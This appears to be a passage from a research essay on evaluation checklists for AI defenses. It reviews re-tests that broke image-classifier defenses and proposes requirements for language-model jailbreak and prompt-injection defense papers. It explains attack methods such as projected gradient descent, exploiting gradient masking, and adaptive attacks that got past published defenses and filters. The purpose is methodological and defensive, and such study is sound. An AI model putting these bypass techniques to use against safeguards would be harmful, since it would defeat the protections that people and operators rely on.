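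Jinnath and Zhao also examined the explanations for 2,074 "no" answers in the main conference and classed 44.9% as inadequate because they were ten words or shorter. That standard is too harsh, since a sentence such as "We collected no new data" can be a complete explanation. They acknowledge that word count is a basic measure. Authors left 213 of the explanations blank, about one in ten, and these are clearer failures.

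These results show that publishing a form does not guarantee that authors complete it carefully, but they don't show whether publication helped, because the comparison includes no earlier, unpublished forms. Jinnath and Zhao also didn't test how many "yes" answers were true. They linked the answers to the sections authors cited, which would make such a test possible, and noticed some poor matches. For example, when asked whether they had discussed the risks of their work, some authors cited a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses.

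STAI-X, a small conference held in 2026, compared authors' declarations with their code. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe the process in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. For 36 accepted papers, the conference asked authors to declare which program produced each table and figure and how much of that result an outsider could reproduce. AI agents then examined the code, and human reviewers approved each complaint before it went to the authors.

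The reviewers raised 20 issues in ten of the papers. Fourteen involved missing code, and nine of those were in a single paper, whose authors acknowledged that several programs they had declared available were missing. The conference would not publish a paper until its authors had resolved every issue. All ten teams updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues.

At STAI-X, as at *BMJ Open*, authors who had already filled in a form corrected specific faults once someone pointed them out, but at STAI-X publication was also at stake. The figure of ten papers out of 36 is not an estimate of how many had faulty declarations, because some of the problems were errors in code that did exist, and the checkers lacked the time or computing power to fully reproduce 68 of the 133 tables and figures.

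### What a "no" costs at NeurIPS

The current NeurIPS form grew partly out of the 2019 checklist. NeurIPS (2021) said that its broader checklist drew on the 2019 one, sometimes using its exact wording, and on guidelines about ethics and data documentation.

The 2026 form has 16 questions, and authors must justify each answer in a sentence or two. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors that it will reject, without review, any paper that lacks the form, and will publish the form with each accepted paper. It also says that a "no" is "perfectly acceptable" with a proper justification, and that "no" and "not applicable" are generally not grounds for rejection. For example, authors may answer "no" and explain that error bars would have taken too much computation.

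NeurIPS warns authors that reviewers will not look favorably on a "no" to two checklist questions: whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions, and, for experimental papers, whether the paper discloses enough to reproduce the main results. Authors may withhold code unless it is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new benchmark.

This leniency is reasonable because if a "no" led to rejection, authors would feel pressure to answer "yes" whatever they had done, and readers learn more from an honest "no" than from a false "yes". But a form on which "no" is acceptable cannot serve as an evaluation prerequisite.

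It is also unclear how much the answers count. The instructions to authors say that the conference will ask reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. But in the handbook for the main program, NeurIPS (2026) only invites reviewers to use it as a tool, and reminds them that a "no" to some questions is typically not grounds for rejection.

NeurIPS is stricter with papers about evaluations and datasets. If such a paper's main contribution is reusable software, such as a toolkit for testing models, NeurIPS (2026) requires the code at submission and asks reviewers to check that the link works and the program can run. A paper without code faces rejection unless its authors have a convincing reason. Reviewers therefore check the code themselves instead of relying on what the authors declare. The same requirement could apply just as easily to defenses that work as software,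 since they can also come with a link.

### Reproducible but wrong

Most of these requirements are meant to support reproducibility, which Pineau and colleagues define as redoing an experiment with the same data and analytical tools. Successfully reproducing a result gives some protection against invented numbers, copying errors and undisclosed settings, but a badly designed experiment will produce the same misleading result each time.

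Data leakage is a common problem in machine learning. A model should be tested on examples it has not seen. If test examples, or information about them, get into its training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Anyone who reruns the researchers' code on the same data will repeat the leak and get the same inflated score.

Pineau and colleagues note that published code often contains mistakes and that writing a program afresh from a paper's description has significant value. They still favor publishing the original code, because checking it is much easier than starting from nothing.

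A correct declaration can lead a checker away from an error, as one of the STAI-X papers shows. Its authors declared that one table came from saved experimental results. In a later experiment, Dong and colleagues had AI agents audit the paper three times with the authors' completed form and three times with a blank one. With the completed form, all three agents assembled the table from the saved results and did not rerun the experiments. With the blank form, one agent traced the numbers back to the program that had generated the data. The table reproduced correctly, but the program used a different threshold from the one described in the paper.

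The weak point in defense research is usually the attack. A fixed attack had a success rate of about 0% against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and anyone who repeated it should get the same result, even though an adaptive search broke most of the same cases. Publishing the code for a fixed test helps skeptics mainly by making it easier to build a different attack, which is needed to test the claim.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that a researcher who had fabricated results could answer "yes" to every question on the NeurIPS checklist, which therefore "verifies intention, not execution". The paper makes the same objection to REFORMS, a 32-item checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, whose contents were agreed on by nineteen researchers from computer science, social science and biomedicine. It calls REFORMS more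 comprehensive than any earlier checklist, but REFORMS also relies on authors' own reports.

That objection is correct, but fraud is probably not the main reason defense claims fail. JBShield and Data Sentinel did run adaptive attacks. Those attacks were weak, and a system that verified every experiment could still have certified them.

NeurIPS asks its reviewers to judge reproducibility separately from support for a paper's claims. Its main program criteria list whether a paper gives an expert enough information to reproduce its results under "clarity", and whether the evidence supports the claims under "quality" (NeurIPS, 2026). The checklist covers reproducibility much more thoroughly than it covers whether the evidence supports the claims.

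Suppose a team finds that its defense stops 99% of the attacks in a public collection. If it publishes the code, the attacks, the exact model version and the error bars, and admits that it used only one collection, it could truthfully answer "yes" to every question about its experiments. None of the 16 questions asks for a threat model, or whether anyone designed an attack against this particular defense. The closest is the first question, which asks whether the paper's main claims match its contributions and scope. Under the guidance for that question, the claims should reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize. If the abstract calls the defense "robust to prompt injection", the right answer is "no", but a team that believes its defense is robust will answer "yes" in good faith.

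## What happened when research on adversarial examples got an evaluation checklist?

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for researchers who defend image classifiers. It is almost entirely about attacks on defenses, a topic the NeurIPS form does not cover. Other researchers have since re-tested many defenses from the years just before and after the checklist, so this field is the closest precedent for a checklist on language model defenses.

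### How to fool an image classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The standard case is a photograph with changes so small that a person would hardly notice them. In research on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as ships and frogs, the usual limit is 8/255, meaning the attacker may change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

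An attacker who has a copy of the network doesn't need to guess which changes will work. If *L* is again the penalty for a wrong answer, the gradient of *L* shows which way to change each pixel to make the penalty larger. Projected gradient descent, the most widely used attack, takes many small steps in that direction:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

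At each step, the attacker raises or lowers every pixel by a small amount α, whichever increases the penalty. The function Proj then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to the limit.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes three common types of defense. The first, adversarial training, trains the network on adversarial examples. The second adds a detector that rejects altered images, and the third cleans up each image before it reaches the network.

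Many of these defenses stopped the usual attacks without removing the weakness. Suppose a defense rounds off the network's output scores. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the scores unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can find them by trying slightly larger changes and watching the scores. Researchers call this gradient masking.

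By 2019, researchers routinely re-tested published defenses and usually found that they failed. A 2017 paper showed how to bypass ten detection methods, and Carlini and colleagues wrote that researchers who tried to design defenses against adaptive attacks had rarely succeeded. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later work showed more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective.

### The 2019 checklist

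The checklist has three groups of items. The first covers flaws that can invalidate a robustness claim. Under these items, authors should state a precise threat model in which the attacker knows how the defense works, run adaptive attacks on the whole defense, report accuracy on unaltered images, and describe every attack and its settings. They should also release their code and the trained network, with a one-line script that runs the defense on an image.

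The second group covers common pitfalls. Authors should use varied attacks, including some that don't rely on gradients, and let each one run long enough. If the defense uses randomness, such as noise added to each image, the attack should average over many random draws. The third group covers special cases and includes an attack test for anyone who invents a new attack.

Most of these items require an experiment, while most items on CONSORT or the NeurIPS form require a disclosure. An author who followed this list would therefore have to change the research as well as the write-up.

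Several checklist items are sanity tests, which compare an attack's results with what any working attack must produce. They don't require inventing a better attack, so a reviewer can often apply them to numbers already in the paper.

| What should happen | Why a different result points to a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Many steps succeed more often than one | Extra steps can only help an attack that works correctly |
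| Success rises as the attacker may change more | Every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one |
| With no limit, the attack always succeeds | The attacker could simply replace the picture with a picture of something else |
| An attacker who sees inside the network beats one who sees only its outputs | The first attacker can do everything the second can, so doing worse suggests gradient masking |
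| Doubling the number of steps makes no difference | If success rises, the attack had stopped too early |
| An adaptive attack beats one that ignores the defense | If it doesn't, the adaptation isn't working |

Some results are impossible for any defense. An attacker who may change each color value by half of the full scale can turn any picture solid gray, and a classifier can then do no better than guess. If a paper reports accuracy better than guessing under these conditions, its attack is faulty.

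An attack can pass all these tests and still be weak, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues called their items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They made "Do not mindlessly follow this list" the first item on the checklist. Their example of a strong defense that did not satisfy every item was adversarial training, which has since held up better than almost any other defense. They also expected authors to make different mistakes in future and planned to keep updating the list. They wrote that other researchers should keep re-testing defenses even if every author followed the list. At the time, they counted about one re-testing paper for every ten that proposed a defense.

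### Thirteen more broken defenses

The first large re-test after the checklist came a year later. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defenses from three leading machine learning conferences and got past all of them. They succeeded even though, by their account, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks had risen from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

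The rise in adaptive testing is the best evidence that authors in this field changed their practices, but the checklist can explain only part of it. The share using adaptive tests had already reached a third before the checklist existed. Six of the 13 papers appeared at conferences held between late 2018 and June 2019, so their authors had probably submitted them before the checklist came out. The three shares also come from defenses that researchers had picked for re-testing, not from a survey of the whole field. Tramèr and colleagues, a team of four that included three of the checklist's authors, credit "recent community efforts and guidelines" with a noticeably positive impact, without singling out the checklist.

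The table shows six of the 13 results. Each figure is the share of images that the defended network still classified correctly under attack, so a stronger attack produces a lower figure. Asymmetrical Adversarial Training also rejects suspicious images, and its figures are for a setting where it wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary images.

| Defense | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the re-test | Main fault in the original attack |
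|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50.0% | 0.16% | It relied on gradients that the defense had made useless |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48.4% | 0% | It stopped after too few steps |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | Under 5% | Rounding errors spoiled the gradients |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 55% | 37% | It pursued the wrong goal |
| Mixup Inference | About 57% | 43.9% | It averaged finished attacks, not the gradients at each step |
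| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% | It ignored the defense's randomness at each step |

The defenses in the last three rows kept some robustness, but adversarial training can account for most of it. Mixup Inference's underlying network scored 42.5% without the defense, so the defense added little. ME-Net did worse than adversarial training alone, which gives over 40% on the same type of network.

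Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for this. They conclude that the original authors had the right tools but used them badly.

### Satisfying an item without doing the work

ME-Net shows that even a careful team can run an adaptive attack that isn't adapted to its own defense. The defense deletes random pixels from each image and reconstructs the image from the rest. Other researchers had broken similar defenses by computing gradients as if the reconstruction left the image unchanged, and ME-Net's designers reused that method. But each step of their attack used only one random selection of pixels, so the next step, with a different selection, could undo its progress. They restarted the attack several times, which does not solve this problem. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 random selections at every step, the accuracy of the version without adversarial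 training fell from 35% to 15%.

The ME-Net paper also included two adaptive attacks of its own. Both were less effective than the reused one, which is a warning sign under the last sanity test in the table above. Tramèr and colleagues say researchers commonly reuse an attack that broke an earlier defense without considering how to adapt it to the new one.

The checklist item on using different attacks is just as easy to satisfy superficially. Ensemble Diversity listed many attacks, but three of them were nearly the same and ran for only ten steps each. With 250 larger steps and a few restarts, one of those three reduced accuracy from 48% to 7%. A very different kind of attack eliminated the remaining accuracy.

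The mistake in evaluating Asymmetrical Adversarial Training would be harder to catch with a better checklist. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the defense's designers "seemed to have done everything right", and at first expected the defense to survive. The defense has one detector for each category, and an attacker who wants a frog classified as a ship only has to fool the ship detector. The designers tested one version with an attack meant to raise the scores of all the wrong detectors together, which wasted much of the small change the attack was allowed to make. Aiming at one category at a time cut that version's accuracy from 30% to 11%. A reviewer could have found this mistake only by working through the attack's objective.

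Other mistakes were in plain sight. Three of the 13 papers reported results that failed the 2019 sanity tests:

- The Error Correcting Codes paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when the attacker could turn every image gray, although guessing among ten categories gives 10%.
- A detector for altered speech recordings withstood some attacks that had no limit on how much they could change the sound.
- A defense called Generative Classifiers kept some accuracy under unreasonably large changes.

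The first of these papers appeared at NeurIPS in December 2019, ten months after the checklist. Its authors looked at the right graph but misread it, citing the fall in accuracy as "crucial evidence" that the defense was genuine when it suggested the opposite. Reviewers at leading conferences accepted all three papers. For such papers, the problem was that nobody applied the checklist items properly, just as authors filled in CONSORT forms and journals did not check them.

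The sanity tests would not have been enough for all 13 papers. *The Odds are Odd*, a paper on a detector, reported catching 71.4% of attacks and showed no clear warning signs, partly because it gave few results beyond the detection rates. In the re-test, every attack fooled the classifier and the detector caught none. Three more papers did not explicitly analyze adaptive attacks, and two of those came out in 2020, a year after the advice was published.

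### What did improve

The designers of all 13 defenses had published their code or supplied it on request, which made the re-test much easier than earlier ones. When researchers re-tested a group of defenses in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues. Sharing code also helped settle disputes, since 12 of the 13 design teams confirmed that the new attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

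Code does not stay usable for long, though. For *AutoAdvExBench*, researchers collected 211 varied defense papers with public code and spent a few hours trying to run the code for each. They succeeded with 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries and missing instructions, and the researchers don't suggest that the other papers were wrong. The 2019 request for an installation guide and a one-line script was meant to prevent these problems.

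Like the 12 language model defenses that Nasr and colleagues re-tested, these 13 defenses were not a random sample. Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different strategies, and when two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they included only one. But they reported every defense they initially selected, so they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks.

A broader re-test from the same year found that overclaiming by a wide margin was far from universal. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran a standard set of attacks on 49 defended networks whose behavior involves no randomness. They measured lower accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks, and more than 30 points for eight of those. For the other 36, the published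 figure was roughly right, at least against these attacks. The true gaps may be larger, because a better attack could lower accuracy further, and some authors did not reply or could not supply their networks. The most robust networks mostly used some form of adversarial training. An exception was the network that best resisted the attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which came from a method designed to make robustness provable.

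### A planted weakness

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, turned the attack test from the 2019 checklist into a procedure that authors can apply to almost any image defense. A model broken in some unrelated way would say little about whether the attack works on this defense, so they keep nearly all of the defended network and plant a weakness in its last layer:

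1. Take a test picture and make many slightly altered copies of it (usually 999), all within the attacker's limit. Make one more copy altered by the full amount allowed.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network, but stop just before the last layer, which turns the network's internal description of the picture into an answer.
3. Train a new last layer to give one answer for the original and the slightly altered copies, and another for the fully altered copy. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this picture.
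4. Run the paper's own attack on the modified network, starting from the original picture. At least one successful alteration now exists for certain, because step 3 created it.
5. Repeat this for several hundred pictures and count how often the attack finds an alteration that changes the answer. An attack passes if it succeeds at least 95% of the time.

As a control, the tester also tries random alterations. If these succeed about as often as the attack, the planted weakness was too easy to find, and passing the test is little evidence that the attack is strong.

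Defenses with detectors need two versions of the test. The attack must find an altered picture that the detector accepts in one version, and an altered picture that the detector rejects in the other. An attack that ignores the detector may pass one version by luck but is unlikely to pass both.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defenses, and 11 failed. Six of these defenses were also among the 13 studied in 2020: k-Winners Take All, The Odds are Odd, Error Correcting Codes, Mixup Inference, EMPIR (which combines networks of different numerical precision) and Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy (which changes how the network is trained). EMPIR was the only one of the six whose original evaluation passed the attack test. Together, the two studies cover 20 different defenses.

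The most persuasive results concern two defenses that nobody had broken before. The attack in one paper found the planted weakness for only 4% of pictures. This led Zimmermann and colleagues to check the paper's code, and they found that part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. After they fixed this and allowed the attack more steps, it passed the test perfectly, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to 1% or less. The other paper's attack had ignored the detector it was supposed to evade. A better attack cut that defense's robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%. In both cases, the test did what a reviewer would need by exposing a bad evaluation before anyone had a successful attack.

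The researchers knew before they began that the original claims for the other 11 defenses were wrong. None of the 13 evaluations was sound, so the 11 failures show how often the test catches a bad evaluation but not how often it would wrongly reject a good one. The test may sometimes be too strict, because four of the improved attacks also failed it even though they were strong enough to break their targets.

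Two flawed evaluations passed the test. EMPIR's designers used a sound attack but gave it the network's own answer for each picture instead of the correct one. When the network had already made a mistake, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test could not reveal this error because the modified network's answer for the original picture is always correct. For the second defense, random alterations succeeded over 75% of the time, so the planted weakness was too easy to exploit and almost any attack would have passed.

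A pass therefore shows only that the attack can find one weakness in a slightly modified version of the defended network. The weaknesses in the real network may be harder to find, and the defense's authors may have made a mistake elsewhere in the evaluation. The test also leaves them some discretion. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack passes, then checking that the attack does much better than chance. They don't specify how much better, so a team that wanted a pass could settle for a small margin.

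### Standard attack suites

Croce and Hein tried instead to remove the authors' judgment from the evaluation. They admired the 2019 guidelines but found that even papers that tried to follow them could produce poor evaluations. They blamed the need to tune each attack by hand for each defense. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks in sequence with fixed settings, adjusts the step size automatically, and counts the defense as having failed on a picture if any of the four succeeds. It uses about as much computation as authors were already using on average. Its results on the 49 networks show that a fixed procedure can catch many overclaims without any skill from the user.

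Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defenses based on this suite. To get a verified entry, designers must hand over their trained network, and the ranking's maintainers attack it themselves. This is a limited evaluation prerequisite, since someone other than the designers runs the test and can withhold a place in the ranking, but designers can still publish a paper without one.

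This works only for defenses that the suite can measure. RobustBench excludes networks that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimization problem each time they classify a picture. Croce and colleagues explain that such features often make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that no standard attack evaluates them reliably. The exclusions keep the ranking reliable, but they leave out many of the designs that most need an independent test. The ranking also depends on agreed limits on how much an attack may change a picture, such as 8/255. Attacks on language models have no such limit, and researchers who study them have largely gone back to static tests.

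Even an eligible defense can look stronger than it is. The version of k-Winners Take All that RobustBench tested had a published accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting one of AutoAttack's four attacks 30 times reduced it to 7.4%. Croce and colleagues responded by adding an automatic warning to AutoAttack, based on a 2019 sanity test. The warning appears when the attack that uses only the network's outputs finds weaknesses that the gradient-based attacks missed. Tramèr and colleagues report that AutoAttack had been run on four of the 13 defenses they studied and only partly succeeded against two that they broke completely. AutoAttack can't be applied directly to detectors.

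Designers can also tailor their defenses to a fixed suite of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argue that for any attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Croce and Hein accept this limit and offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, and RobustBench invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

Another complaint is that the suite is too harsh. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that at the usual limit of 8/255, simple detectors could spot AutoAttack's altered images almost every time, and concluded that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair point about attackers who use the suite unchanged, but AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and the 2020 re-test showed how easily an attacker who knows about a detector may get around it.

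Researchers still use both the checklist and the AutoAttack suite. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of whether networks leak their training data, cites the 2019 checklist and names adaptive attacks among the checklist's requirements. It then measures robustness with AutoAttack, which is not adapted to any particular defense. That is sensible for a paper that isn't proposing a defense, but a paper that did propose one could also cite the checklist and leave out its most important item, adaptive attacks.

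Automated tools may eventually replace attacks designed by hand, although Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that none could. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could write a working attack after reading a defense's paper and code. In early 2025 the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses, and language models have become much better at programming since then.

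## What should a defense paper have to show before it claims robustness?

Researchers who defend language models can't adopt the 2019 image-classifier checklist unchanged, because several of its items depend on gradients or on a limit to how much an attacker may change an image. Various groups have proposed their own requirements, but *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, found no single protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models.

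### Who has proposed what

Nasr and colleagues conclude from their re-test that small static tests can mislead, that surviving an automated attack is necessary but not sufficient to show robustness, that human testers still find weaknesses automated searches miss, and that automated judges can be unreliable. They advise academics to spend time attacking their own defenses by hand, since designers are often best placed to find the weaknesses, and to make it easy for others to test those defenses.

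Narisetty and colleagues wrote a protocol for testing defenses that control an assistant's actions. In it, the attacker knows the policy that the defense enforces, and testers report how often attacks succeed, how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes with and without the defense, how often the defense asks the user to approve an action, and how much computation the defense adds. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) focus on the attack success rate. They want researchers to define what the rate measures, compare only rates that measure the same thing, check that the test requests are harmful, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and type of attack.

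Other proposals are for companies that develop leading models. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests such models, describes five steps for evaluating "safeguards", a company's defenses against misuse. A developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and writes a justification that these measures are enough. Outside organizations should gather or review some of the evidence. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI policy, recommends in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that developers also report false alarms on harmless requests, how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and how the model performs after a bypass. Developers should do this for each major way they offer a model,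 because the safeguards may differ.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts to write a reporting standard for tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. A low score in such a test suggests the model is safe, so a careless tester makes the model look safer, just as a careless attacker makes a defense look stronger. Several STREAM items would suit defense papers with little change. Under these items, authors report the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, whether they compared an automated grader with people, and what result would have proved their conclusion wrong. STREAM also cites a checklist for conducting capability tests, which includes registering the analysis in advance and stating the computing budget.

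Like CONSORT, STREAM covers the quality of the report, not of the evaluation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. The reports predate STREAM, so the comparison provides a baseline for measuring its effect later.

### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals disagree about fixed tests. UK AISI includes static evaluations on existing datasets among the kinds of evidence a developer might gather, and GovAI wants shared benchmarks so that readers can compare companies. Nasr and colleagues write that defenses with near-zero attack success on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with a new attack. Shared benchmarks are still useful, because an attack tailored to one defense can't rank it against another. They can expose a bad defense and compare how much defenses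 interfere with ordinary use, but a good score is poor evidence of robustness.

They also disagree about how to treat attacker effort. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defense truly secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could defeat it in a day. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* takes nearly the opposite approach. In its worked example, testers estimate how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, and the developer uses that estimate to calculate how much the safeguards would discourage misuse.

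A company deciding whether to release a model has good reason to care about delaying and deterring attackers. But the effort an attack requires can drop suddenly, because a jailbreak that took the first attacker a week to find may take others only a minute to copy. UK AISI's answer is to keep measuring that effort after release, for example by paying people to report new jailbreaks. A company can do that, but researchers publishing a paper usually can't.

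The last conflict is about openness. Nasr and colleagues urge researchers to release their code. A page from UK AISI summarizes a Canadian government institute's case for being as open as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive details, such as insights into jailbreaks. McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving such details to an independent organization, which adds a statement to the report. The conflict is smaller than it looks for defense papers, because authors can release the defense and keep their most dangerous attacks private. A skeptic who can run the defense doesn't need the authors' attacks.

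### Eight requirements

The table combines these proposals with the attack test from image research. Authors could meet every requirement in form only.

| Requirement | Fault it targets | How authors could meet it in form only | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Claims too vague to test | Describe an attacker too weak to matter | Whether the attacker in the tests matches the one in the abstract |
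| Tests adapted to the defense | Reused attacks | Change one setting of a published attack | Whether the adapted attack beats the original, and what the authors tried after it failed |
| Success rate against effort | Figures for a single attempt | Stop before the success rate rises | A curve up to a budget fixed in advance, and whether it is still rising at the end |
| Human testers | Weaknesses that automated searches miss | Give a few colleagues an afternoon | The testers' number, experience, hours, pay and knowledge of the defense |
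| Validated judges | Answers scored wrongly | Compare the judge with people on easy answers only | Both kinds of error, with and without the defense |
| Harm to ordinary use | Defenses that block too much | Test only requests that nobody would mistake for harmful ones | Tasks completed and false alarms, including on borderline requests |
| Attack test | Attacks that would have failed against anything | Plant an obvious weakness | Success with the defense off, and on a copy with a known weakness |
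| Access for outsiders | Results that nobody else can challenge | Publish code without the trained model | Whether a stranger can run the exact version tested |

### What each side knows

A threat model should state what information the defense receives, as well as what the attacker knows. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) placed a filter in front of two open models and sent each model disguised harmful requests, 100 at a time. When the filter received the requests as an attacker would send them, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44. When the researchers showed the filter the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98 of every 100, and attack success fell to 1%, from between 25% and 48%.

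No filter in a real product would receive the plain request, so the second result doesn't measure protection. Zhang and colleagues found that this mistake is easy to make. The official test code for one defense stores only one version of each prompt, with no separate record of what the attacker sent and what the attacker wanted. Four other published test programs had the same gap. Researchers who reuse such code may pass the plain request to their defense without noticing, and readers would have to check the text the filter received to find out.

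Whether authors adapted their attack to the defense is harder to judge from outside, as JBShield showed. It helps to know what they did after their first adapted attack failed. Narisetty and colleagues found that on tasks in the messaging program Slack, their adapted attack succeeded less often against Progent than the standard one (4.2% against 10.8%). They suspect that the wording meant to fool the defense also made the instructions less persuasive to the assistant. If they are right, the obvious next version would use wording that does both. Readers can judge adaptation better if a paper includes a log of, say, five revised attacks than if it only calls its attack "adaptive".

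### Counting attempts

How much does a clean record prove? As an illustration, suppose that 100 independent attempts against a defense all fail, and let *p* be the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which equals 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/100} \approx 0.03$$

If all 100 test attacks fail, the testers can put a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the attack success rate, because a higher rate would produce 100 failures less than 5% of the time. The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those 100.

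More attempts lower the bound but don't remove this limit. The program-code filter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, so the same formula gives a bound of 0.02%. But the attacker in that study learned from each failure, so the attempts weren't independent, and another attacker might have tried different ideas. A better reason to trust the filter is that readers can inspect its code and see what it blocks.

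For a second illustration, suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, which many papers would report as a good result. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

or 63%. At the 3% bound from the first illustration, it is 95%. A defense could therefore survive 100 attempts and still be almost certain to fail during the next 100.

The 63% figure assumes that every test case is equally hard. If a defense always fails on one case in 100 and never fails on the rest, 100 attempts at each case still break only 1% of them. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a related effect when they varied the settings that control how randomly two versions of Llama 2, an older open model, pick their words. At most settings, the success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20%, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts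 rose as the output became more random. Two defenses with the same single-attempt rate could also differ in how often they fail over repeated attempts.

Both sides of a comparison also need the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper that reported 89% success for its new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. The new method had 392 attempts at each request, while the older one was scored on a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt leads to success 98% of the time. A defense paper could similarly make its defense look stronger than it is by allowing many attempts without the defense and only one with it. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend fixing the number of attempts in advance.

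### Testers, judges and ordinary users

Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human testers full details of the defense. If a company reports a thousand hours of testing without a successful attack, that is much weaker evidence when the testers didn't know how the defense worked. Hours are also only a rough measure of effort, because an expert may quickly find an attack that many beginners miss. A paper should therefore report who the testers were and how they were paid, and ideally how long the same people took to break the model without the defense.

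Someone or something then has to decide which attacks succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's mistakes distort the result. If α is the true attack success rate, *t* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *w* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate is

$$t\alpha + w(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet it flags 46% of answers from the first system and 60% from the second. The accuracy figure doesn't show that the judge makes different errors on each system. It catches 76% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones from the first, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second.

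A defense can change how a model's answers look, and therefore how often the judge errs. Authors should check the judge on answers from both the defended and undefended models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports a check of this general kind. It compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 answers and gave both error rates for each judge.

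A test can also include requests that don't belong in it, even if the judge scores the responses correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from a published collection. Only one clearly broke the company policy that the collection was based on, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. Requests like these inflate the undefended model's attack success rate, and a defense that refuses them gets credit for unhelpful refusals.

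A defense paper should measure harm to ordinary use separately, and the result can depend heavily on the setting. Progent did little harm to ordinary use in *AutoDojo*, but Narisetty and colleagues found that it lowered task completion under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task. They used a small model both as the assistant and to write Progent's rules, which may explain much of the loss, but the result still matters to companies that run small models.

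A low false-alarm rate can be misleading too. Two of the filters that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as images, but they also blocked none of 100 harmful requests sent as images, because they can read only text. Authors should measure false alarms and attack success on the same kinds of input.

### How much a pass is worth

A requirement makes a claim more believable only if weak defenses tend to fail it. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 defenses are robust, the other 900 are weak, and every robust defense passes a certain test.

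Suppose 100 of 1,000 defenses are robust and all 100 pass a test. If 90% of the weak defenses also pass, there are 910 passes, and passing raises the chance that a defense is robust from 10% to just 11%. If only 10% of the weak defenses pass, there are 190 passes, and the chance rises to 53%. The test could be equally thorough on paper in both cases, but how useful it is as a checklist item depends on how often weak defenses pass it.

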